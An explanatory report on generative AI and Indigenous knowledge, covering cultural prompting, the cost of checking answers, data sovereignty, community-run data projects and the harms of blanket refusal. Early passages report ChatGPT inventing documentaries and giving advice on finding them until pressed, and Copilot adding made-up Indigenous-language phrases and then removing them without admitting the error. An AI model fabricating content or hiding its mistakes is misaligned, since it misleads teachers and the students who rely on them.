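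In The Point, the researchers describe asking both chatbots for a Welcome to Country, which only an Elder can deliver. Other people can give an Acknowledgement of Country, a personal statement of respect. ChatGPT called the request "wonderful" and wrote guidance for an Acknowledgement, but kept calling it a Welcome. Copilot explained the difference correctly, then added made-up phrases in an Indigenous language without being asked. When the researchers objected, it removed the phrases without admitting the error.

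For a lesson on Indigenous Australians in the Second World War, ChatGPT listed documentaries that don't exist. When the researchers questioned the list, it gave detailed advice on how to find them. The researchers had to keep questioning it to get a reply that the documentaries were made up.

These errors differ in how much a user must know to catch them. Anyone can look up a documentary title, and a teacher who knows that Welcomes and Acknowledgements differ can read about the difference. Only a speaker of the language may be able to confirm that a phrase is invented. One wartime lesson plan included an instruction for students to write as an Indigenous person and "emphasise empathy". The instruction contains no false statement to check, so a teacher would have to recognise from experience that the exercise could produce racist portrayals and hurt Indigenous students in the class.

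Alterator and his colleagues report examples of errors but not rates, so their article can't show how often a teacher would meet each one. La Trobe University's *GenAI and teaching Indigenous history*, a statement about the same study, adds that the tools often separate knowledge from its authors and custodians. This makes an answer harder to check, because the teacher can't tell whose knowledge it contains or whom to ask about it.

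The central difficulty is that users can't check an answer unless they already have the knowledge they are asking for. Someone who asks a chatbot what a pūrākau records in order to find out can't check what it says. An Elder who already tells the pūrākau can, but may not need to ask.

A draft can be useful to a knowledgeable teacher even if it teaches them nothing about their culture, because it is often easier to spot a mistake than to write a lesson. One kumu (teacher) said that a set of Hawaiian-based lessons took about six weeks to build with other teachers, and she described the time that AI saved on preparation as "huge". Fourteen of the 15 kumu found it very or extremely challenging to find culturally relevant computer science materials in Hawaiian.

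A teacher without that background has to find someone who has it. One kumu in the study learns stories about the school's town from his wife, who grew up there. Another gets information from a *kupuna*, an elder. Mhasakar and colleagues warn that relying on Native Hawaiian and long-resident teachers to validate sources can overburden them. If thirty teachers each save some drafting time by generating a lesson, and all of them send their lessons to the same elder, that elder has thirty lessons to correct.

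Pasting a recognised account into the prompt makes checking easier, but someone has to find that account first. The librarian in the Hawaiian study relies on a few databases that Hawaiians made and own, and finds them slow to search.

Asking the model for references can make people less careful. Clark and colleagues cite research in which citations raised users' trust in an answer even when the citations were random. People also differ in how much they are able to check. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a survey of the work people do to make AI usable, found that users who faced several kinds of mismatch consulted more sources before acting on an answer, while those with infrastructure problems checked less. The survey did not focus on Indigenous peoples, but a remote community with a poor internet connection could face both problems.

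### Measuring the effort of correction

Errors range from those that take a minute to fix to those that editing cannot fix. *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* (2025) calls this range "cultural distance" and uses it to compare how much work different tasks require of teachers.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recorded corrections directly. They had 60 people in India and 58 in the United States write four short texts in English, three about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, about half the Americans and 36 of the Indians saw suggestions from GPT-4o of up to ten words, which they could accept or ignore. The others wrote without help. The evidence is indirect for this report's question, because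 the study compared two countries and the writers could not give the model instructions.

The first food suggested to the Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The suggestions became more Indian once a writer typed something that pointed to India.

| Average result | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per text without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
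| Time per text with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |
| Texts in which the writer changed or deleted an accepted suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |

Both groups wrote faster with suggestions, and the time they saved did not differ significantly. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the Indian writers had to put in more effort for similar benefits, partly because they edited suggestions in more of their texts.

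The editing figures don't support this well. To test the difference, the researchers drew 100 random samples from the same texts and treated each sample as a separate observation, which makes a small difference look far more certain than it is. There were only 144 Indian texts and 116 American ones. Even if we treat every text as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.635 × 0.365 / 144 + 0.594 × 0.406 / 116) ≈ 0.061

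or about 6 percentage points. The observed difference of 4.1 points is therefore only about 0.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The Indian writers also accepted a larger share of suggestions, so they probably had more of them to edit.

The researchers also found that Indian writers got less productivity from each suggestion. They calculated this by dividing a writer's total speed, not the speed gained from AI, by the number of suggestions accepted. If two people both write 0.4 words a second, one who accepts four suggestions scores 0.10 and one who accepts five scores 0.08, even if the extra suggestion did no harm. The researchers left out texts with more than seven accepted suggestions, but that only partly solves the problem.

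The changes in the writing itself are better evidence. On a scale where 1 is the most similar, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. A program trained to tell the two groups apart was right 90.6 per cent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 per cent with them. For the emails about leave, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Those emails didn't ask about foods or festivals, so the change wasn't limited to which ones people mentioned.

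One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. Another, who had suggestions, described lights, sweets, gifts and "happiness and warmth". Nothing in the second text is false, and it probably took less time to write. Timing the task would show only the time saved, because the writer didn't do the work of restoring the missing detail.

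### Is one sentence of prompting cheap?

The extra work may seem small, because a user can type "answer from mātauranga Māori" in a few seconds. Luther and Brown call cultural prompting a simple solution, and it is cheaper than training a new model for each culture. They consider it unrealistic, at scale, to rely on users to switch the language of their prompts. Their method puts the cultural instruction in the system prompt, which an app's operator can write once for everyone. That could work well for a Kaiapuni school, where the operator knows what kind of lessons the teachers want, but it works less well for a general chatbot, whose users belong to thousands of peoples.

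For an individual user, most of the work is checking the answer. Suppose the framing takes 15 seconds to type, the answer makes six claims about the people's knowledge, and tracing each claim takes ten minutes. Typing then accounts for 0.4 per cent of a job that takes just over an hour. These figures are invented, but checking would take longer than typing unless the user spent two and a half seconds or less on each claim.

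Someone who is just curious may read the framed answer without checking it, so the framing sentence adds little work for them. But they won't know whether the answer came from Māori sources or from the model's idea of what Māori people say. If a teacher or a builder acts on an unchecked answer, any error in it can affect the students or whoever lives in the house.

Even if it takes only 15 seconds, the same people have to do this extra work repeatedly. The kumu who had to ask for a Hawaiian epistemology wanted the model to use Hawaiian ways of knowing automatically when asked for a Hawaiian language lesson. This is safer than guessing a user's culture from a name or a greeting, because the user has said what the lesson is about.

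### What saved instructions and memory can fix

ChatGPT and Claude let users save instructions that apply to every new conversation. Both also offer projects, which store instructions with uploaded documents, and ChatGPT's memory feature carries details from one conversation to the next. These features remove most of the repetition, but by the figures above, someone who asks a hundred questions would save about 25 minutes of typing and still have a hundred hours of checking to do.

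In 2025, Clark and colleagues reviewed both companies' products and published policies and found no tool that let users check whether an answer had followed their preferences. A saved instruction to use mātauranga Māori could therefore stop working, or affect only the greeting, without the user noticing. A project can help more if it includes a recognised account that the user is entitled to upload.

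Saved settings can also require people to disclose who they are. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that apps could ask users for a personal profile or samples of their writing, so that suggestions fit them better. An Indigenous user's profile could name their people, home community and family connections, and a company would hold all of this information.

The people who would have to fill in these profiles often have little trust in AI. In *Relational Futures*, Carlson and Worrell studied how Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people encounter AI. They ran an online survey with 36 respondents and held yarning circles, a form of group conversation, with 22 participants. Many expressed limited trust in AI and were willing to refuse to use it. Participants worried about the appropriation and flattening of Indigenous knowledge, and about how little they could see of how companies build and run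 these systems. The sample is small and the findings are initial, but Indigenous researchers led the study and asked people directly.

A personal profile also fits poorly with Indigenous data sovereignty, because only one person consents to it, while Carlson and Worrell say that Indigenous data sovereignty includes collective rights. A user can decide to reveal their own ancestry, but a remark about a grandmother's stories may also concern relatives who never agreed to share them.

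Users can avoid some of this by writing an instruction that describes the task instead of themselves, such as "When I ask about land or water in Aotearoa, include relevant mātauranga Māori and name the source." This doesn't reveal whether the user is Māori, and it gives the model less reason to guess what the user believes. Memory is harder to control this way, since a user may mention a relative or a home town in passing and forget that the app has kept it.

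### Refusing, and giving up

Users can also decide that the work isn't worth it. In the Australian research, refusal did not mean rejecting technology altogether. *Been briefed* (elliottbledsoe.wtf, 2026) reports that the participants used AI a lot but tended to have low confidence in it. One participant told Carlson and Worrell that AI can miss cultural nuance and community dynamics, so cultural authority must stay with "mob", meaning Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Another feared that people who stay out will be "left behind" and have no say in how companies design these systems.

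Some people stop using a tool because it has worn them out. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) asked people in several American communities about speech recognition. To be understood, 82.8 per cent reported repeating themselves, 72.9 per cent speaking louder and 71.3 per cent slowing down. One participant described using a "white voice" with Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The mostly Native American group in Tucson, Arizona, reported the most problems, and 80 per cent of them had stopped using the technology. These figures are about voice systems, so they are indirect evidence about prompts. They show how many people did the extra work but not how long it took. A developer that surveyed only its current users would miss nearly all the people who had given up.

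## What a prompt cannot supply, and what to use instead

Better prompting can't fix some faults in a framed answer. A prompt can't give a model knowledge that nobody has written down or that a people keeps to itself. It also can't grant permission to share knowledge or the authority to speak for a people.

### Unwritten and withheld knowledge

For *Tribal Knowledge Cocreation in Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wang, Chen and colleagues interviewed ten members of Native American nations in December 2023 after showing them a chatbot's answers about their own peoples. The study reports that these peoples pass on knowledge mainly by word of mouth, from elders to the young. A member of the Muscogee Nation noticed that the chatbot mentioned the stomp dance but left out its origin. The dance keeps the everlasting fire, which is at the core of the Muscogee religion.

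Better prompts could have fixed some of the faults that the interviewees found. The chatbot omitted the Washita massacre of 1868, a major event in Cheyenne and Arapaho history, but historians have written about it at length, so a more specific question might well have brought it up. It also called the Sicangu "Brule Sioux", a name they find disrespectful, and a user who knows this can correct it in one sentence. But a better question can't retrieve a story that only an elder remembers, because the model has no text to draw on.

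Lewis and colleagues point out that much Indigenous knowledge is held in songs, dances and stories instead of text. CIRES's *When the stars remember* (2026) gives the example of Lakota star knowledge. *IKTRACE* rejects the assumption that a large enough collection of data will eventually contain all the cultural knowledge a model needs. A transcript of what an elder says would leave out the place and the occasion, and someone would still have to decide who may use it.

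Other knowledge is missing because communities choose not to share it. A Kickapoo interviewee told Wang and colleagues that some ceremonies are only for members. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation, makes the same point about private knowledge in Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism*. An answer about such a ceremony should leave out what the community keeps private. A model that invents the missing details misleads the user, and one that takes them from an anthropologist's old notes may expose what the community has closed. A scoring rubric that rewards cultural detail, as the Igbo one does, would score an answer that exposes the ceremony higher than one that leaves the details out.

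### Permission belongs to the community

Users can paste any text they find into a prompt, whether or not they are entitled to use it. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026) explain in *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence* that Indigenous data sovereignty puts data under the laws and protocols of the nation they came from. In cloud computing, "data sovereignty" means instead that data fall under the law of the country where the server stands. Under the Indigenous meaning, Māori protocols govern a Māori recording even if it is stored on a server in Virginia.

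Maui Hudson also helped write the CARE principles for Indigenous data, which grew out of a 2018 workshop in Botswana. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The questions below illustrate how the principles could apply when a user wants to give a chatbot a recorded narrative, but they are not part of the principles.

| Principle | Question to settle before pasting in the narrative |
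|---|---|
| Collective benefit | What does the community gain from this use? |
| Authority to control | Who in the community may decide, and have they agreed? |
| Responsibility | Who will answer to the community if the chatbot distorts the narrative? |
| Ethics | Could this use harm the people concerned, even if it is legal? |

One person's consent may not be enough. *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* describes a meeting with American Indian and Alaska Native people where attendees did not accept that individual rights override harm to the group. The workshop was about genetics, but the same reasoning applies to family narratives. The Māori technologist Amber Craig describes information as a living *taonga*, or treasure, that people look after instead of owning. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), she warns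 that companies will take this knowledge and sell it back to Māori.

Publication also doesn't settle whether AI systems may use the material. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project forbids unauthorised data mining and, according to *IKTRACE*, once demanded that AI repositories delete material someone had improperly extracted. In Pursuit's *AI is distorting archaeology and flattening Indigenous Knowledge* (2026), researchers at the University of Melbourne also object to AI systems that scrape and reuse Indigenous cultural property without consent.

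Taken to an extreme, this would stop anyone from discussing a published book. Hikuroa wrote his briefing for policymakers, and a user who quotes a few lines and credits him is presumably doing what he hoped for. Copying a whole dictionary to train a commercial model is different, and the dictionary's makers had no chance to agree to it.

### A convincing presenter with no community

By January 2026, an AI-generated Aboriginal man named Jarren was presenting wildlife videos on social media pages called Bush Legend. Keagan Mason, a South African content creator living in New Zealand, created him. The pages had about 92,000 followers on Facebook, 89,000 on Instagram and 25,000 on TikTok, according to Te Ao Māori News' *No Mob, No Country*. A wildlife guide who criticised the pages said that Jarren often appeared in ceremonial paint.

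Mason's page descriptions said the visuals were AI-generated, but many followers still took Jarren for a real person. "He's a natural," one viewer wrote. The notice evidently had less effect than his face and manner. Readers could likewise mistake an "Elder" persona's answer for the words of a real Elder if someone copies it out of the chat without the prompt.

Unlike a real Aboriginal presenter, Jarren has no relatives or Elders who can object to what he says, and no community that can correct him. When people criticised the videos, Mason had the character reply that he was not there to represent any culture, and that viewers who disliked the channel should "scroll and move on". People can still hold Mason to account as the owner of the pages.

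Terri Janke, a Wuthathi, Yadhaigana and Meriam lawyer, says that AI has "no Dreaming, no kinship, no connection to Country or cultural obligation". It therefore can't respect rules about who may share a story. She also objects that digital stand-ins take space from real Indigenous rangers. Both objections would hold even if every animal fact in the videos were correct. The case concerns videos, not answers to prompts, but a chatbot with an Indigenous persona has no kin either.

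### Running Horse Collin's argument against an Indigenous AI

Yvette Running Horse Collin, an Oglala Lakota scientist, argued in *Science* in 2026 that there "cannot be an indigenous AI within the current AI framework". The biologist Jerry Coyne quotes her at length in *Is indigenous science really science?* (2026) to disagree with her.

Part of her case is that the publications available to AI contain little Indigenous science, and that the vocabulary of Indigenous science is hard to translate. She says Indigenous languages express many-sided principles together with how they interact, and that nobody can yet translate this into the more linear terms of Western science.

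Translation alone would not be enough because of what she calls the "control", the term for the standard that researchers compare a result with in an experiment. She argues that developers train AI to use Western data and concepts as this standard, so a model uses them to judge whether an Indigenous idea is valid and even what it means. If asked about the Waitepuru stream, such a model would accept the flood map and check the pūrākau against it.

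Her main objection is about purpose. As she describes them, Western scientists treat discovering and sharing knowledge as the aim of research, while Indigenous scientists hold that "information must come with a purpose". For the Lakota, research must help preserve all life. A language model calculates a likely output without anyone first deciding what it is for. In her view, there is no right answer until people have agreed on an ethical purpose and process.

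A user could try to meet this objection by writing a purpose into the prompt, such as "Give only advice that protects all life around the stream," and that might well change the conclusion. But Running Horse Collin's requirement covers how people seek, protect and use knowledge, including whether they should ask at all. By the time the user writes the prompt, developers have already gathered the text and trained the model for other ends.

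Her claim about the control is easier to test. Researchers could give models matched claims from two knowledge systems, ask them only to explain each one, and count how often they add doubts. The default answers in earlier studies tend to fit her description, but this doesn't prove that a model must judge by Western standards whatever the prompt.

She isn't against working with scientists. According to *The Importance of Protocols*, the abstract of a talk for a history of science meeting in July 2026, she is developing protocols for collaboration between cultures and sciences. Lakota Elders asked her to do this and direct the work, so she has a kind of authority that a model given a persona prompt only imitates.

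### Coyne's objection

Coyne denies that Indigenous science and Western science exist as separate things, let alone as equals. He defines knowledge as justified true belief, and says that a traditional claim becomes part of science only when someone tests it. His best example comes from England, where people had noticed, before Edward Jenner developed his vaccine, that milkmaids who had caught cowpox did not get smallpox. Jenner's achievement was to test the observation repeatedly and publish the results in 1798.

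Coyne credits Indigenous peoples with similar discoveries. Cinchona bark, which people used against fevers, led to quinine, and the arrow poison curare led to muscle relaxants. But traditions also preserve remedies that fail. Coyne cites a 2009 news report on US government trials of alternative medicine, which had cost $2.5 billion over ten years. Echinacea for colds and ginkgo for memory did no better than dummy pills, while ginger capsules may have helped with nausea from chemotherapy.

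These trials are a good reason not to trust a remedy just because many people use it. We can infer less from them about Indigenous knowledge, since the list also includes shark cartilage for cancer and other products sold as supplements. Coyne's rule is also stricter than his definition. He accepts that Polynesians acquired knowledge of navigation by trial and error, yet says nothing counts as knowledge until someone has tested it by the methods of modern science. Navigators who kept finding distant islands had good grounds for their beliefs long before a scientist examined those beliefs.

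A milder rule, that somebody must have tested a claim fairly, would avoid this problem. It would still exclude an untested cure, but it would admit much of the maramataka, the Māori lunar calendar, whose teachers taught pupils to keep checking it. Lewis and colleagues likewise say that Indigenous ways of knowing include observing, forming hypotheses and testing them, along with practices that science leaves out.

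*More touting of indigenous knowledge as coequal with modern science* (2026), an earlier post on Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, describes Indigenous knowledge as local and usually practical. Coyne means this as a limit, but someone building beside a particular stream needs local knowledge. In *Time to Support Indigenous Science*, Kimmerer and Artelle reach the opposite conclusion to Coyne's and ask how institutions can support Indigenous science in creating a sustainable future.

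### Describing a knowledge system and judging its claims

Much of this dispute doesn't affect whether a model can describe a knowledge system faithfully. An atheist can explain Catholic doctrine correctly. Coyne and Hikuroa both say that mātauranga Māori includes ethics and spiritual matters, but they disagree about what follows from that.

| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| What purpose must Lakota research serve? | The word of recognised Lakota knowledge keepers |
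| What does the taniwha mean to people of the stream? | Their own accounts |
| Has the stream changed course on the flat land? | Physical evidence, including what the pūrākau records |
| Does a plant medicine reduce fever? | A fair trial |
| Should anyone build there? | The facts about the stream, together with a view of what people owe to it |

Running Horse Collin's complaint about the control is strongest for the questions about purpose and meaning, because a model that keeps using geology to correct the taniwha story is no longer describing what the story means. Coyne has the strongest case for demanding tests when a false belief could hurt someone. A parent with a feverish child needs to know whether the medicine works, and they can't learn that from an accurate account of its place in a tradition.

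A framed answer can therefore explain a claim in the people's own terms and then give the test results in a separate sentence. For the stream, it would present the taniwha as Hikuroa does, then add that the channel on the low ground has often moved after floods.

This separation is not neutral, because mātauranga joins facts to values. Someone who accepts Hikuroa's warning about using one system's tools on another could fairly say that the second sentence answers the outsider's question. That is a reason to label the sentence as an answer to that question, but not to omit it when someone's safety depends on it.

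### Giving the model documents that a community has approved

The alternatives to a better prompt supply different things, and none supplies everything.

| Alternative | What it can add | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Community-approved documents | Written knowledge that the people concerned have chosen | Unwritten knowledge, and authority to speak |
| Data and models run by Indigenous organisations | Community control over permission and access | Independence from outside suppliers |
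| Research led by Indigenous scholars | Aims and designs that start from Indigenous knowledge | A tool that most people can use today |
| An answer that names sources, limits and people | A way to reach those with authority | The knowledge itself, if nobody is free to help |

A chatbot can draw on documents through retrieval-augmented generation, which automates the pasting that a careful user would do by hand:

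1. A program splits the documents into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
2. It does the same with the user's question and finds the passages with the most similar lists.
3. It adds those passages to the prompt and tells the model to answer from them.
4. The model writes an answer, and the program can show the user which passages it supplied.

The model can still misread a passage, and the search can miss one that matters. A story about a lizard's tail doesn't mention houses or foundations, so a search for advice on building might not find it unless someone from the community has added a note on what it records.

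The best-documented attempt began with the Omaha Tribe of Nebraska, whose Tribal Council endorsed the study in a resolution. In October 2023, Gupta, Chen and Tsai had 18 members try the free version of ChatGPT (*Utilizing Large Language Models in Tribal Emergency Management*, 2024). The members typed questions about floods, tornadoes, government aid and the tribe itself, and said what they thought as they read the answers.

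The participants generally found ChatGPT easy to use and liked its detail, but they found the answers too generic, and too long for an emergency. Answers about the tribe often left out treaties and the history of its land. One participant noted that an answer about the federal disaster agency, FEMA, omitted the controversies over its record. All 18 wanted answers more specific to their community, and some suggested connecting the chatbot to the tribe's Facebook page, where people could also learn about food distribution.

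This trial used ordinary ChatGPT with no tribal documents, so it shows what people wanted added but not whether adding it works. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one tribe and that researchers and participants had unequal power. The model, GPT-3.5, is also long out of date.

In later rounds of the project, which *Indigenous AI* describes, the team uploaded a collection of documents from the Sac and Fox tribe to a chatbot that cited its sources, and refined the design with tribal members. It then built TribalLLM, which lets people report flood damage and draws on a local database with information from several tribes. An earlier study, *Co-design disaster management chatbot with indigenous communities*, had found that members of two tribes favoured a chatbot for reporting disasters.

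The project is good evidence that tribes will help design such a tool. It did not compare answers with and without the documents, so how much the documents improved the answers is unknown. The team also had trouble obtaining authentic knowledge because little of it was written down and past harm had made people wary, though personal contact built trust. The people Wang and colleagues interviewed similarly advised developers to listen to elders, use writings by tribal members, and visit tribal governments in person.

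A people may not have approved the public documents written about them. For *IKTRACE*, Inuit partners helped define nine categories of knowledge, and programs then searched 417 public documents on the Canadian Arctic for them. One expert checked a fifth of the names and terms that one program had found and accepted about 95 per cent. The program can evidently recognise a mention of an Elder or a place, but the check did not assess whether the author treated the Elder's knowledge fairly. The team plans a chatbot based on material that experts and community partners have validated. New guidelines for publishers could make such material easier to identify. According to a 2026 article from Native News Online, titled *Indigenous Scholars Establish Guidelines for Governance of Indigenous Data in Scholarly Publishing*, a group led by Lydia Jennings drew them up to protect Indigenous peoples' rights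 over their data in scholarly work.

### Data and models that Indigenous organisations run

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has spent more than 30 years building an archive of community stories and te reo Māori. It holds over 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers. To train a speech recognition system, Te Hiku Media asked people to read phrases aloud. In ten days, about 2,500 contributors recorded more than 200,000 phrases, or 300 hours of labelled speech.

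Sapignoli and Hudson think people took part because they knew Te Hiku Media. Elders helped to collect and label the recordings. Te Hiku Media turned down companies that offered to buy the recordings. Its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship, requires that any use of the data benefit Māori. The system now runs a transcription service, and Te Hiku Media helps other Indigenous communities to build their own.

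This is strong evidence that a community can gather good data without giving up control of it. It is weaker evidence about question answering, because a speech recogniser transcribes speech and does not reason from mātauranga. An organisation that controls its own system could also show a restricted narrative only to members it has verified, which a public chatbot cannot do from a prompt alone.

Cost is the main obstacle to going further. Te Taka Keegan, who earlier led work on Google's Māori-language interface, tested how well models handle questions in te reo and adapted tools and prompts to improve their answers. He concluded that building an entirely Māori generative model would cost too much, and suggests adapting existing models and giving them controlled access to mātauranga that Māori hold in their own repositories. The wider project he worked on made the same compromise, and tried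 to gain authority over as much of the process as it could.

Sapignoli and Hudson warn that such projects still depend on supply chains they don't control and on large cloud companies. Some communities are trying to reduce this dependence. Craig's community at Papawai Marae is considering how to recover data about its land and water and host that data on its own land. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), UNESCO is promoting data commons, in which communities set the terms for access to their languages and cultural data.

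### Research that starts from Indigenous knowledge

Abundant Intelligences, the six-year programme that Lewis and colleagues lead, goes further than adding documents. Its researchers come from 16 Indigenous communities in New Zealand, North America, the Pacific and Africa. They object to treating intelligence as a property of an individual pursuing goals, and want to design AI around relations among people, land and other beings.

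The two positions are compatible, because Running Horse Collin rules out an Indigenous AI within the current framework and the programme hopes to change that framework. On either view, a prompt such as "answer from a Lakota perspective" would come too late, after other people have decided what the system is for.

The programme has produced research questions, community meetings and early designs, but nothing yet that someone beside the Waitepuru stream could use for advice. There is also little similar work to compare it with. Sapignoli and Hudson cite a review that found 53 papers on Indigenous knowledge and AI from 2013 to 2023, only six of them Indigenous-led.

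### An answer that says where its knowledge stops

Most users have no access to a community-run system. They can still ask an ordinary chatbot to name its sources, state what it lacks and say whom to consult. For the house by the stream, a good answer might read:

"Daniel Hikuroa's 2018 briefing describes a pūrākau about a taniwha whose tail flicks from side to side where this stream reaches the plain. He explains that the channel there has often changed course after floods. This answer does not include what local hapū know but have not published. I suggest asking them, and an engineer, before you build."

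This invented answer claims no membership, and a reader can check its central claim in a few minutes. It also presents the gap as a limit of the answer, so the builder won't assume the published story is complete. The evidence for this approach is thin. The Sac and Fox chatbot cited its sources, which its developers believed made it more credible, but people can also trust random citations. Nobody has tested whether users would contact the hapū, or whether the hapū would want them to.

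### When a refusal also silences people

Refusing every request for an Indigenous perspective, to be safe, would leave the user with the default answer, which for the stream is the flood map alone. It would exclude invented Elders, but also Hikuroa's published account. A reply that only says "ask the community" has a similar effect on someone who has no contacts there or whose house is flooding that night.

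It would also fail Indigenous people who want to use the tool. Davis (2026), in *Protecting Tribal College Data in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that tribal colleges in the United States increasingly use AI for teaching and administration. Brookings' *Avoiding the next digital divide* describes Tribal Nations that are adopting AI, as well as the risk of misrepresentation. One of the Omaha participants thought a chatbot could help people who can't speak or hear well enough to make an emergency call.

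At New Zealand's national kapa haka festival in 2025, the group Angitū performed a haka about the benefits and dangers of AI. Its leader, Pere Wihongi, said the group had composed part of it with ChatGPT and then refined the words. The performers, who had the authority to speak for Māori that ChatGPT lacked, decided which of its words to keep.

The objection is a good argument against blanket refusal, but it does not justify personas or the release of restricted knowledge. A chatbot can explain what Hikuroa published without posing as a Māori elder. It can't verify whether someone asking about a members-only ceremony is a member, so it should refer that person to the community, even though this will frustrate some who are entitled to know.

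Sapignoli and Hudson note that communities may also reject AI altogether. A people that does this with its own knowledge is using the same right that Te Hiku Media used when it turned down the companies. If a technology company refuses on a people's behalf without asking, it takes the decision away from them again.
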